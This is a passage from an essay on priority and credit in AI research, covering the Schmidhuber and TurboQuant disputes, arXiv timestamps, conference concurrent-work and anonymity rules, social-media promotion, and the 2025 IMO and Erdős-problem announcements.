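which is the transformer's sum with one step missing. Suppose the table holds the values 5 and 9 under the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.8, 0.6). The fast network returns 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4. A transformer first converts the scores 0.8 and 0.6 into positive weights that add up to 1, here 0.55 and 0.45, and returns 6.8 (ignoring a scaling constant).

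In *Munich 1991*, Schmidhuber calls his network an "unnormalized linear Transformer" and dates it to 26 March 1991. The equivalence holds for transformers that leave out the conversion step. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber use "linear Transformers" and "Fast Weight Programmers" as two names for the same thing in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*. In practice, the standard transformer keeps every key and value, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while the fast network's table has a fixed size and new entries interfere with old ones.

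The eight Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 traced its matching step to work on machine translation from 2014 onwards, not to Schmidhuber's 1991 paper. Their claim to novelty was a network that relied entirely on that step and translated better than its rivals. Schmidhuber's paper also had predecessors, since Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson had both published memories built from summed products in 1972. Schmidhuber added a network that learns what to write into the memory. Other researchers recognise the connection, and Raschka's *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper* includes the 1991 paper in a short history of language models. But the similarity alone is not evidence that the Google researchers used Schmidhuber's work.

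### The Turing Award and the Nobel Prize

Schmidhuber made the same arguments when he objected to two prizes. One was the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun received for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks. Schmidhuber replied that the three had repeatedly republished other people's methods without credit. His list of neglected pioneers includes Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in Ukraine in 1965, and Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed the convolutional network in Japan in 1979.

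Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hopfield's 1982 network stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, and it can restore the pattern from a damaged copy. Shun-ichi Amari had published a network with this kind of storage in 1972, and Schmidhuber accused the committee of rewarding plagiarism. Stephen Grossberg, another pioneer of the 1960s, also complained that the prize was for models the winners did not discover. Hopfield added an energy function that never rises as the units update one at a time. This shows that the network settles into a stable state, and it allowed physicists to study the network with methods they had developed for magnets.

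LeCun answered Schmidhuber in a 2022 interview. He said that having an idea, getting it to work on a toy problem, getting it to work on a real one, explaining it and deploying it are separate achievements, and that giving all the credit to whoever had the idea first is ridiculous. Hinton wrote in 2020 that debating credit with Schmidhuber in public only encourages him.

LeCun's argument is a good reason to divide credit among everyone who contributed to a result over time, but it does not excuse leaving the early work out of a bibliography. Schmidhuber's objection to such omissions is the stronger half of his case. The Nobel committee also honoured "foundational discoveries and inventions", and influence alone is a weak justification for that wording.

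### TurboQuant and RaBitQ

The documents in a dispute that began in March 2026 show more of what the later party knew. AI systems store text and images as vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Quantization shrinks a vector by rounding each number to one of a few levels, such as four levels when each number gets two bits. Rounding works badly when a few numbers are much larger than the rest, so several methods first rotate the vector at random. This spreads the vector's length evenly across its numbers, which then follow a nearly bell-shaped distribution whatever the original vector was, so the designer can choose good levels in advance.

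| | DRIVE and EDEN | RaBitQ | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2021 and 2022 | May 2024 | April 2025 |
| First use | Training one model across many machines | Searching for similar vectors | Language models' working memory, and search |
| Random rotation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Levels at two bits, before final scaling | ±0.453, ±1.510 | ±0.5, ±1.5 | ±0.453, ±1.510 |
| Correction for rounding | Computed for each vector | Computed for each vector | None, or one extra bit per number |

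*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and New York University, cited RaBitQ but described it as a "grid-based" method without mentioning its random rotation, and called its theoretical guarantees "suboptimal, likely due to loose analysis". ICLR accepted the paper in January 2026, and Google promoted it in March.

RaBitQ's first author, Gao, objected publicly that month. Gao says in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ* that Majid Daliri, TurboQuant's second author, asked for help debugging a Python translation of RaBitQ's code in January 2025, so he knew how the method worked. Gao's team explained by email that May why the guarantee was optimal. Gao also quotes Daliri as admitting that the speed comparison ran RaBitQ on a single processor core. TurboQuant ran on a powerful graphics chip, and its paper did not disclose the difference.

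Daliri replied on OpenReview with four points, which Machine Heart's *TurboQuant's Alleged Misconduct* summarises. He said that random rotation was standard before RaBitQ, and that TurboQuant's novelty lay in deriving the exact distribution of the rotated numbers and the best levels for it. The authors would correct the statement about RaBitQ's guarantee, he said, because they had found a strict bound in its appendix. He also said that speed was not central to their contribution, and that the critics had complained only after TurboQuant became famous. Gao's timeline contradicts the last point, as it includes emails in May 2025 and a letter to the conference chairs that November.

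Daliri was right to concede the point about the guarantee. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, compare the number of bits each method needs to keep errors below a chosen size. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, states RaBitQ's bound in the same form. Reducing the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a million takes roughly 0.8 extra bits per number under RaBitQ's guarantee. TurboQuant's authors bounded only the average squared error, and from that alone the same improvement takes about 6.6 bits. (The method may do much better in practice than its proof promises.)

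His claim to novelty holds up less well, though not because of RaBitQ. In April 2026 the inventors of DRIVE and EDEN entered the dispute with *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues, 2026), which shows that the basic version of TurboQuant is EDEN with its final scaling factor fixed at 1. They had already published both the distribution and the levels. For vectors of 128 numbers, choosing the factor properly reduces the error by only 0.13% at one bit and 2.25% at four, so the two methods are nearly the same. The matching levels don't prove copying, because anyone who computes the best four levels for a bell curve gets the same figures. Gao had called RaBitQ the first method to combine random rotation with quantization and an optimal guarantee. His team now acknowledges DRIVE and EDEN too, which it says it learned of only recently.

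Ben-Basat and colleagues credit TurboQuant with demonstrating that such compression works in a variety of settings. Gao and colleagues tested how well a language model finds a fact hidden in a long text when each method compresses the model's working memory. At about 3.5 bits per number, RaBitQ scored 0.98 and TurboQuant 0.96, but at 2.5 bits the scores were 0.95 and 0.71. Gao and colleagues are an interested party, and they had to repair TurboQuant's released code before it would run, but they have published everything needed to repeat the test.

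Engineers have adopted EDEN, RaBitQ and TurboQuant. Intel added EDEN to its OpenFL software in 2022, and Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) built RaBitQ into an NVIDIA search library, as described in *GPU-Native Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with IVF-RaBitQ*. The database company Qdrant has a compression scheme based on TurboQuant, according to Mellor (2026) in *Qdrant and TurboQuant compression*. Google's search library also uses TurboQuant, as Mirrokni (2026) describes in *GINGER*, but this is weaker evidence of influence because Mirrokni is one of TurboQuant's authors.

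The emails show that the TurboQuant team knew about RaBitQ, but they don't show that TurboQuant's design came from it. Because TurboQuant cites RaBitQ, plagiarism is a poor description. The better-supported charge is that the team described its closest rival inaccurately and didn't correct the description after RaBitQ's inventors had explained the error.

### Whether AI research forgets older work

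Some of these quarrels might never have started if AI researchers read more older work. Several studies have measured citation age, the number of years between a paper and the works it cites. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, analysed about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 62% of the works cited were from the previous five years and only 17% were more than ten years old. The median citation age rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall.

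*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle et al., 2024) found that the average citation age in language research had fallen 12.8% from its 2015 peak, compared with 2.2% from a 2019 peak in 20 other fields. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) disputes that language researchers are unusual. It examined about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022 and found the same trend in every branch of AI it covered, including computer vision and machine learning. The average citation age fell from above 12 years to below 7. The two findings are compatible, because the decline in language research can be large compared with psychology and sociology but ordinary compared with computer vision.

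Nguyen and Eger attribute the trend to how quickly these fields produce new work, and that alone could explain it. If a literature grows at a steady rate and authors cite it at random, the average citation age is one divided by the growth rate. The average would be 12.5 years at 8% annual growth and 6.7 years at 15%, even if authors were equally willing to cite old papers in both cases.

A bibliography of mostly recent papers doesn't show that anyone has lost credit. Merton observed that the best-known ideas eventually stop being cited because everyone takes them for granted. Nobody cites Leibniz for the derivative, for example. Authors can also miss fairly recent work. DRIVE was about three years old when RaBitQ appeared, but it was written for people who train models across many machines, and RaBitQ came from database research.

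## What a preprint or a self-published post proves

The papers in the TurboQuant dispute were all on arXiv, which dates every submission, so nobody argued about when they came out. Posting a paper there records who had a result by what date, as anagrams and sealed notes once did, and also lets other researchers read the result immediately.

### What arXiv records

arXiv gives each paper a permanent number and shows the day its authors submitted it. The authors can replace the text later, but the replacement becomes a new version with its own date, and the old versions stay online even if the authors withdraw the paper.

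Readers can compare a preprint's versions to see when an idea entered the paper. Suppose a team posts a training method in March without a proof that it always converges. In June a rival publishes a proof, and in August the team adds a similar one to the third version of its paper. People will still cite the paper by its March date, but the team's public claim to the proof dates only from August.

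A posting proves that the authors had the result by the day it was posted, but not that they had it first. A researcher who claims to have found the same thing a year earlier but didn't publish it may be telling the truth, but will need drafts or letters to convince anybody.

A posting date doesn't show that a result is correct. Grigori Perelman posted the first part of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem in topology, on arXiv in November 2002 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians took until about 2006 to confirm that the proof was complete. Until then, the posting established only what Perelman had written and when. Most preprints get much less scrutiny than his did.

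arXiv's moderators also don't check whether somebody else had the idea first. RaBitQ's inventors, for example, posted their paper without knowing about DRIVE. Nor can dates alone show that two teams worked independently. If they post the same result a week apart, the second team probably didn't copy the first team's preprint, but one of its members may have heard a talk about the work or reviewed it for a conference.

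### Web pages, code and forum posts

Researchers also post their work on personal pages, code hosts, company sites and forums. Posting there is quicker than on arXiv and doesn't require a moderator's approval, but it usually gives weaker evidence of a date.

| Where the work appears | Who sets the date | What the author can change later | Whether others cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | arXiv | Can add versions but not remove old ones | Usually |
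| Personal page | The author | Anything | Seldom, unless the right people happen to read it |
| Code repository | The author's computer | Anything, including the recorded history | Often for code they use, seldom for an idea in it |
| Company post | The company | Anything | Often, if the product is well known |
| Forum post | The forum | Usually the text, but not other people's replies | Mostly by people who read the forum |

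The last column describes habits, and there are plenty of exceptions.

Code repositories are less reliable evidence than they look. Git, which most programmers use to track changes, stamps each change with the time on the author's computer, and the author can set that to any date. A host such as GitHub also records when the code arrived, but the owner can overwrite the visible history or delete the repository.

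An outside copy solves much of this problem. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves dated copies of web pages, and anyone can ask it to save one. If an author does so on the day of publication, a rival will find the date hard to dispute. Forum replies also help, because other people wrote them.

Submitting to a conference with open reviewing can also create a public record. Under its 2027 rules, ICLR keeps every submission online after the deadline, even if the authors withdraw it. OpenReview supplies a reference with the title, year and web address but no authors, so that others can cite a paper while it is still anonymous.

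Informal posts sometimes get credit. In June 2023 a pseudonymous hobbyist called kaiokendev described on a personal page how to make a language model read longer texts. The model had been trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and worked poorly at higher position numbers. kaiokendev divided every position by four, so that token 8,192 was given position 2,048. Later that month researchers at Meta posted a paper on arXiv with the same idea, more experiments and some theory. They had heard about the hobbyist's page just before release and acknowledged it as concurrent work.

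In mathematics, a web page can create the same obligation. In 2006 Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an account of Perelman's proof. Part of their account closely matched notes that Bruce Kleiner and John Lott had put online in 2003, and Cao and Zhu acknowledged this in a correction.

The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing, tells authors in its rules to cite relevant earlier work in whatever form it appeared, and says they must credit anything that influenced them. But an author who has never seen a blog post can't cite it, and a reviewer will rarely know whether the author saw it.

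### How recent work has to be to count as concurrent

Authors can't compare a new method with everything that appeared the week before the deadline. Conferences therefore treat very recent papers as concurrent work, and reviewers may not penalize a submission for omitting a comparison with them. The three main machine-learning conferences define "very recent" differently.

NeurIPS (2026) generally counts a paper as concurrent if it appeared online after 1 March 2026, about two months before the submission deadline. An arXiv date counts as much as a journal's. If the date is unclear, the area chair who oversees the submission's reviewers decides. Authors still have to cite and discuss concurrent work, and compare results with it where they can.

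Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors need not discuss work made public less than two months before the full-paper deadline, unless that work shares an author with their submission. The ICML 2026 deadline was 28 January, so the cut-off was 28 November 2025.

ICLR also used a two-month window for its 2026 meeting, but it counted from publication at a peer-reviewed venue. The deadline was 24 September 2025, so papers published on or after 24 July were concurrent. Authors did not have to compare their work with a paper that was only on arXiv, however old it was. (The year before, ICLR called its window four months, although the dates it gave, 1 July and 1 October, are three months apart.)

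Whether a paper is accepted can depend on these differences. Suppose Alice posts a method on arXiv on 1 May 2025 and doesn't submit it anywhere. Bob finds the same method independently and submits his paper to ICLR by the September deadline. Alice's paper is almost five months old by then, but no peer-reviewed venue has published it, so reviewers can't reject Bob's for leaving out a comparison. ICLR rejects his paper in January for another reason, and he submits it unchanged to ICML by 28 January. ICML treats Alice's paper as prior work, so a reviewer can reject Bob's for adding nothing to it. He would have faced the same problem in September if ICLR had used ICML's rule, or if Alice had published in a journal on 1 July.

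These rules don't change the fact that Alice was first at both conferences. They also don't excuse borrowing, and NeurIPS explicitly treats any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date. The seven months between highway networks and residual networks would be much too long for the two to count as concurrent under the 2026 NeurIPS and ICML rules, while ICLR's 2026 rules would excuse a missing comparison with a paper that was only on arXiv.

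### The conflict with anonymous review

A preprint establishes priority for particular people only if it carries their names, and reviewers may see those names. This problem grew as preprints became more common. In 2007, about 1% of published computer science papers had a copy on arXiv. By 2017, the figure was 23%, and in machine learning and theoretical computer science it was over 60%. More than half of the 2017 copies appeared before or during peer review.

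Some reviewers come across the authors' names while searching for related work, and others look for them deliberately. In surveys at two 2021 conferences, ICML and EC (which covers economics and computation), more than a third of the reviewers said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Since conferences discourage this, the true share may be higher.

ACL tried to solve the problem by limiting when authors could post. *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing* (Foster, Hearst and colleagues, 2017) reports 623 responses, from about a fifth of the membership. Double-blind review was important to 88% of respondents, and 65% thought it mattered more than being able to post preprints, while 9% put preprints first. Supporters of double-blind review said it maintained the quality of papers and prevented unconscious bias against authors from underrepresented groups.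 But over half the respondents seldom or never posted preprints, so many of them would have lost little under a restriction.

Starting in 2018, ACL barred authors from posting a preprint under their own names during an anonymity period, which ran from one month before the submission deadline until they had a decision. They could post one before the period began, but they had to declare it, and ACL asked them not to publicize it further. ACL also barred updates to it, so that authors couldn't post a placeholder early to claim an idea (flag-planting) and fill in the results later.

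The rule was hardest on people who finished their work late. With a deadline on 15 January, a student who finished a paper on 10 December could post it at once, but one who finished on 20 December had to wait for the decision, often until April or later, or submit somewhere other than ACL. Meanwhile, a rival submitting to ICLR or NeurIPS could post the same result. In the survey, people who posted before acceptance often gave timestamping their ideas as a reason, and the anonymity period kept late finishers from doing that.

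In September 2023, ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* asked members about letting authors post and publicize their papers at any time. ACL adopted the new policy on 12 January 2024, effective with the 15 February deadline. Many respondents had already made some of the arguments for it in 2017, saying that preprints speed up research and that a ban would alienate people from neighbouring fields.

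ACL submissions still carry no names, and ACL asks authors not to overpublicize their work because it wants qualified reviewers who can assess a paper without knowing who wrote it. Reviewers must now disclose what they know about a submission, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL's conferences, gives priority to those who don't know the authors. This should work well for most papers, since few people have heard of them, but it will work less well for a much-discussed paper from a famous laboratory, where the authors' reputation is most likely to sway a reviewer.

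NeurIPS similarly lets authors post preprints under their own names but forbids reviewers from actively looking for them, and "aggressive advertising" during review can count as a violation. NeurIPS says it allows preprints partly because they give authors the "date-stamp" of a public posting.

### Early posting and citations

*Is preprint the future of science?* (2021), which covered 69.4 million papers in all disciplines from 1991 to 2020, found that papers with preprints got about twice as many citations on average. Preprints also made work public 14 months earlier than peer-reviewed publication did. Because researchers chose whether to post, the citation difference can't show how much posting itself contributed.

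*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) compared papers from leading computer science conferences that were posted to arXiv before acceptance with those posted after. Those posted before acceptance had 65% more citations in the following year, after adjusting for the authors' publication records, the conference and how long the paper had been on arXiv.

Feldman and colleagues say this finding is not causal. Authors are more likely to post a paper immediately if they think it is important, and such papers would get more citations anyway. The adjustment for publication records doesn't account for this, because even eminent researchers think some of their papers are better than others.

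The order of arXiv's daily announcements provides better evidence that visibility itself can produce citations. Papers appear in order of submission, so an author who submits just after the daily cut-off can get the top place on the next list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers in first place had a median citation count 83% higher than others. Much of the difference came from authors who aimed for the top, perhaps because they had more confidence in those papers. But papers that landed there by accident still had a 44% advantage, which is hard to explain unless more people noticed them.

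Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, then found that in two areas of theoretical physics, papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations, almost as many as those near the top, apparently because readers skim the middle. These studies are old, and a machine-learning list can now run to hundreds of papers daily. The effect could be larger on a longer list, or it could have faded as people found papers in other ways. If it persists, two teams who post the same result on the same day may get quite different amounts of credit for reasons unrelated to priority.

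### Early posting and acceptance

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether posting before the review deadline raises a paper's chance of acceptance. They studied 10,297 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022, choosing ICLR because it publishes decisions on rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They matched each of 1,486 early-posted papers with one that wasn't posted early but was similar across 18 characteristics, such as topic, length, the authors' citation counts and the rank of their institutions.

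Matching can't remove differences in quality that nobody has measured. Elazar and colleagues therefore used later citations to estimate how much better the early-posted papers were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ICLR accepts 50% of early-posted papers and 40% of their matches, and that 58% of the early-posted papers later become highly cited, compared with 50% of the matches. The 8-point gap in citations suggests that the early-posted papers were better to begin with. Subtracting it from the 10-point gap in acceptance leaves 2 percentage points as the estimated effect of posting early.

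They repeated the real calculation nine times, counting citations over one, two or three years and using three different thresholds for "highly cited". The estimated effect was below 4 percentage points in seven of the nine versions, and in four it was not statistically significant. They found no significant difference between better-known and lesser-known authors, or between higher- and lower-ranked institutions.

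The method assumes that posting early doesn't itself increase citations over a fixed period. If it does, perhaps because the early authors get credit for an idea that others also had, then some of the citation gap comes from the posting and not from quality. The calculation then subtracts too much and understates the effect on acceptance. Elazar and colleagues doubted that such an effect was widespread, noting that nobody had demonstrated one. Haque and Ginsparg's results for papers listed first by accident are a reason for some caution, since they show that visibility alone can raise citations. Still, a large effect on acceptance would be surprising given these results.

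### Whether preprints help unknown authors

Some researchers defend preprints as protection for people without a reputation, and others complain that they favour the famous. Preprints do protect unknown authors, because a paper posted on arXiv keeps its original date however many times reviewers reject it, even if a rival publishes while the author is resubmitting.

Junior researchers seem to value this protection. In the ACL survey, graduate students were about a third of the respondents but two thirds of those who always posted preprints of their papers. Women were less likely to have this protection, since about 34% of them posted preprints at least sometimes, compared with 51% of men.

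Evidence for the complaint that preprints favour famous authors is limited. Reviewers who can see authors' names may well be biased, but Elazar and colleagues describe the research as mixed. Tomkins and colleagues found in 2017 that reviewers favoured well-known authors and universities, while Madden and DeWitt found no such bias in 2006. Among ICLR's submissions for 2019 and 2020, early posting was associated with acceptance rates up to five percentage points higher for most authors and about three points lower for completely unknown ones. That comparison couldn't separate the effect of posting from the quality of the papers. Elazar and colleagues tried to separate the two and found no significant difference between the groups, although they could have missed a small one.

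Preprints from famous institutions get somewhat more attention. At ICML in 2021, a preprint from one of the ten top-ranked institutions had reached about 11% of the researchers surveyed in its area, compared with 7% for other preprints. At EC the figures were 22% and 18%. Most of the researchers surveyed hadn't seen the preprint in either case.

Unknown authors may lose more through the rules on citation. ACL excuses authors who miss an unrefereed preprint, especially one that is recent or "not widely cited", and ICLR doesn't require comparisons with papers that are only on arXiv. In the 2017 survey, only 14% of ACL reviewers said they would penalize a paper for failing to cite a very relevant preprint, and 20% for failing to compare results with one. Some leniency is reasonable because authors can't read everything, but an unknown author's preprint is the kind most likely to have few citations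 and no published version. Even if its author can prove the date, other researchers can choose not to cite it without breaking a rule.

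## How social media changes who gets credit

A date on arXiv can show who published a result first, but researchers can only cite work they have heard of. Many of them hear about new papers on social media, so someone who is noticed first can get the citations for an idea that another person published earlier.

### From a post to a citation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mei puts up a web page in March describing a faster way to train networks. In June, Tom explains the method in a thread to his 100,000 followers on X (formerly Twitter) and names Mei in the last post. Of the 2,000 researchers in the area, 40 have read Mei's page and 500 have read at least the start of Tom's thread. In July, Tom's group posts a paper on arXiv that uses the method and credits Mei in one sentence.

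A year later, 5% of each group of readers write papers that need a reference for the method. That makes 2 authors who learned of it from Mei and 25 who learned of it from Tom. The 25 look for something to cite and find Tom's paper. Later authors copy the reference from those 25 papers. Tom has credited Mei twice, and her page still has its March date, but most of the field now cites Tom.

Papers rarely cite social media posts. *Which papers cited which tweets?* (2020) searched the Scopus database of scholarly literature and found only 2,909 papers that cited a tweet, although the number was growing quickly. In one of the three most cited tweets, Jason Priem proposed the word "altmetrics" for measures of online attention to research. Priem kept the credit for the word, but an idea that exists only as a post will usually reach the literature through someone else's paper.

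A company can also hold a press call, in which it briefs journalists before a release so that their articles all appear at once. Researchers read the news too, and coverage may affect which papers they cite. In 1991 the sociologist David Phillips and colleagues compared medical papers that the *New York Times* had covered with similar papers from the same journal that it hadn't. The covered papers received about 73% more citations in the first year. The journalists might have picked the better papers, but in 1978 a strike stopped the *Times* from selling copies for twelve weeks while its staff went on preparing an edition for the archive. Papers covered in those unsold editions had no citation advantage, which suggests that publicity produced the extra citations.

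### Two accounts that recommend AI papers

In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in AI. They wanted X accounts that regularly shared new preprints, had a large audience and did not mainly promote their owners' work. Only AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki qualified. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273, half of them within a day of being posted on arXiv.

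The researchers paired each shared paper with one that the account had not shared. Both papers had to come from the same venue and year and fall in the same bands for number of authors and for the authors' citation records. Among the papers that met these conditions, the researchers chose the one whose title and abstract were closest in topic, as measured by a language model. They found matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared.

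| Account | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

The papers the two men share may be cited more because they are better. Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores for 939 pairs of shared and unshared papers and found no significant difference. Before any correction for quality, a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely than its match to be in the more-cited half and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The researchers then adapted the method that Elazar and colleagues had applied to early posting, and used the review scores to subtract differences in quality. The estimates shrank but remained statistically significant at every threshold they tried.

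This correction works only if reviewers' scores capture whatever makes a paper popular, and they may not. For example, a paper that releases a useful dataset can get lukewarm reviews and hundreds of citations, and an experienced recommender might spot such a paper. The researchers also couldn't match papers by institution, because too many affiliations were missing, and they didn't match on when, or whether, the unshared papers went on arXiv. Every shared paper had a preprint, so some of the gap could come from the head start that a preprint gives.

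A randomized trial avoids these problems, and the trials that Weissburg and colleagues cite found no significant effect on citations. In the larger one, Trevor Branch and colleagues, biologists with big followings, repeatedly chose five articles at random from the same journal and month, tweeted one and left the other four alone. People immediately downloaded the tweeted articles about three times as often as the others. Three years later, the tweeted articles had only 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, and the difference could have been chance.

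The two results may both be right. AI researchers use X more than biologists do, and AK often shares a preprint when few people have seen it. But the trial is a good reason to think much of the gap in AI comes from which papers the accounts choose.

Some researchers have since left X for Bluesky, where the audience for papers seems to be smaller. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025) compared X and Bluesky mentions of papers that several journals published between January 2024 and March 2025. An average of 27 accounts mentioned each *Quantitative Science Studies* paper on X, while the Bluesky average was 12 by one counting method and less than one by another. These were not AI journals, and machine-learning researchers may have moved at a different rate. Bluesky also lets outsiders build their own feeds, and *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that gives each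 user personalized paper recommendations. Feeds like this could make researchers less dependent on a few big accounts.

### Rules against promoting papers under review

Conferences worry that reviewers will see publicity about the papers they are judging. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, has had a press embargo since 2015. Authors may not discuss a submitted paper with the media until CVPR accepts it, according to PAMI-TC's *List of Approved TC Motions*, which records votes by the committee behind the conference. In 2021 attendees voted to extend the ban to social media.

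CVPR's *Author Guidelines* for 2022 set a "social media silence period" from 19 October 2021 to 2 March 2022. The period began four weeks before the original deadline, to prevent campaigns just before submission, and ended when authors received decisions. Authors could still post on arXiv, give academic talks and build a project page, provided they didn't link to the page on social media. A violation could get the paper rejected.

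The organizers argued that groups with many followers could create excitement about a paper under review, and that reviewers might take the excitement as a sign of quality. This would put groups with fewer followers or more scruples at a disadvantage. When people objected that silence would slow science down, the organizers replied that the experts who make scientific progress could still read the papers on arXiv.

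The ban applied only to authors, however, so anyone else could promote a paper freely while its authors risked a violation even by replying. Twenty-two researchers proposed a repeal in 2023. They argued, according to PAMI-TC's meeting notes, that colleagues at the same institution and influential outsiders were still promoting well-known authors' papers, while other authors got no promotion. Attendees approved the repeal by 626 votes to 418, as CVF's *CVPR 2023 Voting Results* records.

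The remaining rules are narrower. CVPR's 2026 rules let authors describe their methods and experiments in public but not mention that they have submitted a paper there, and the press embargo still applies. ICML's 2026 rules likewise allow preprints and talks but forbid authors from advertising work as an ICML submission during review. These rules stop authors from using a conference's prestige to promote work it hasn't accepted, and they do little to disadvantage unknown researchers. But a reviewer can still see many people praising a paper online and recognize it during review.

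Researchers in language processing made similar complaints about ACL's anonymity period, which also restricted publicity. For *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) surveyed 75 of these researchers and interviewed 14 about the period's repeal. One early-career academic, from a country that publishes little in the field, said the policy had slowed junior researchers down by making them less visible. A graduate student at a leading institution said well-resourced groups could get around it by finishing their papers a month early.

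Lifting the restriction hasn't put everyone on an equal footing, though. In 2019, about 8% of ACL papers had a preprint online before the submission deadline, both among the 50 institutions that publish most and among those outside the top 250. By 2025, the share had risen to 52% for the top 50 and 36% for those outside the top 250. In the survey, 5 of 48 respondents in the most productive countries never promoted their papers, compared with 7 of 12 in the least productive. Twelve people are too few for a reliable percentage, but interviewees gave plausible reasons for the difference, including small networks and fear of hostility online. Pranav and colleagues call the pattern "rich-gets-reach", an online counterpart of the Matthew effect.

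The objection to silencing researchers therefore seems right about CVPR's ban on social media promotion, which restricted those with the least publicity and left loopholes for everyone else. It is a weaker argument that unrestricted promotion helps lesser-known researchers, because someone with 200 followers gains little from being allowed to post.

### Two gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

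A two-day lead can affect who gets noticed first. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, took place in Australia in July 2025, and 67 of its 630 contestants won gold medals. On 19 July Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced on X that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. It had worked under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without the internet. OpenAI hadn't entered officially, so it had former medallists grade the proofs.

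Google DeepMind announced on 21 July that its Gemini Deep Think model had also solved five problems. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that Google's and OpenAI's models both scored 35 points, but that the Olympiad had certified only Google's result.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagreed about what the Olympiad's organizers had asked for. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced both accounts. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said the Olympiad's board had originally asked all AI labs to wait before announcing results until they had been independently verified and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked his company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so.

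Other accounts suggest that the companies taking part officially had agreed to wait longer. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Harmonic, another AI company, said the board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. The report also mentions an Olympiad coordinator who disputed Brown's version of the timing. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a round-up of the announcements, places OpenAI's post after the closing ceremony but before the party.

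Hassabis and Brown could both be telling the truth, since OpenAI was not an official participant and may never have received the longer request. If so, the companies that cooperated with the organizers were at a disadvantage. Google brought its announcement forward, while Harmonic planned to keep to 28 July.

The two models got the same score on problems that already had solutions, so neither company had discovered any mathematics before the other. OpenAI gained attention by posting first. When Google's certified result came out, TechRepublic's headline was *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. Hassabis responded by claiming a different first, the "first official gold-level performance grading for an AI system".

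### The Erdős posts and their correction

Three months later, in October 2025, OpenAI staff briefly gave a model credit for other people's theorems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on the website erdosproblems.com. An OpenAI researcher posted that GPT-5 had found an existing solution to one of them, published about twenty years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim then grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had done the same for ten more problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades.

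Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that by 20 October, Weil's post was gone and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim had apologized.

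The literature search by OpenAI's model was a real achievement, and Bloom called it useful and impressive. It found forgotten solutions and so made it possible to credit the mathematicians who wrote them, but Weil's post denied them that credit.

Bloom was unusually well placed to correct the mistake. He ran the list the claim depended on, so he could say exactly what "open" meant, and he replied on the platform where people were reading the claim. A rival company's chief executive then drew more attention to the correction. Public pressure also helped in the TurboQuant dispute, where the authors promised a correction only after RaBitQ's inventors complained publicly.

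A little-known researcher whose work is missing from a popular paper has a harder time getting credit, because fewer people will see the complaint. People who saw the original claim may never see the reply, and if the original post is deleted, they can no longer find the reply there. Even after a successful complaint on social media, the paper's authors still have to post a new version with the missing reference, and researchers who have already cited the old version have little reason to look again.

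## Patents, inventorship and scientific credit

Courts enforce patents but will not order a researcher to cite a rival. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the filing date.

### How a patent differs from priority

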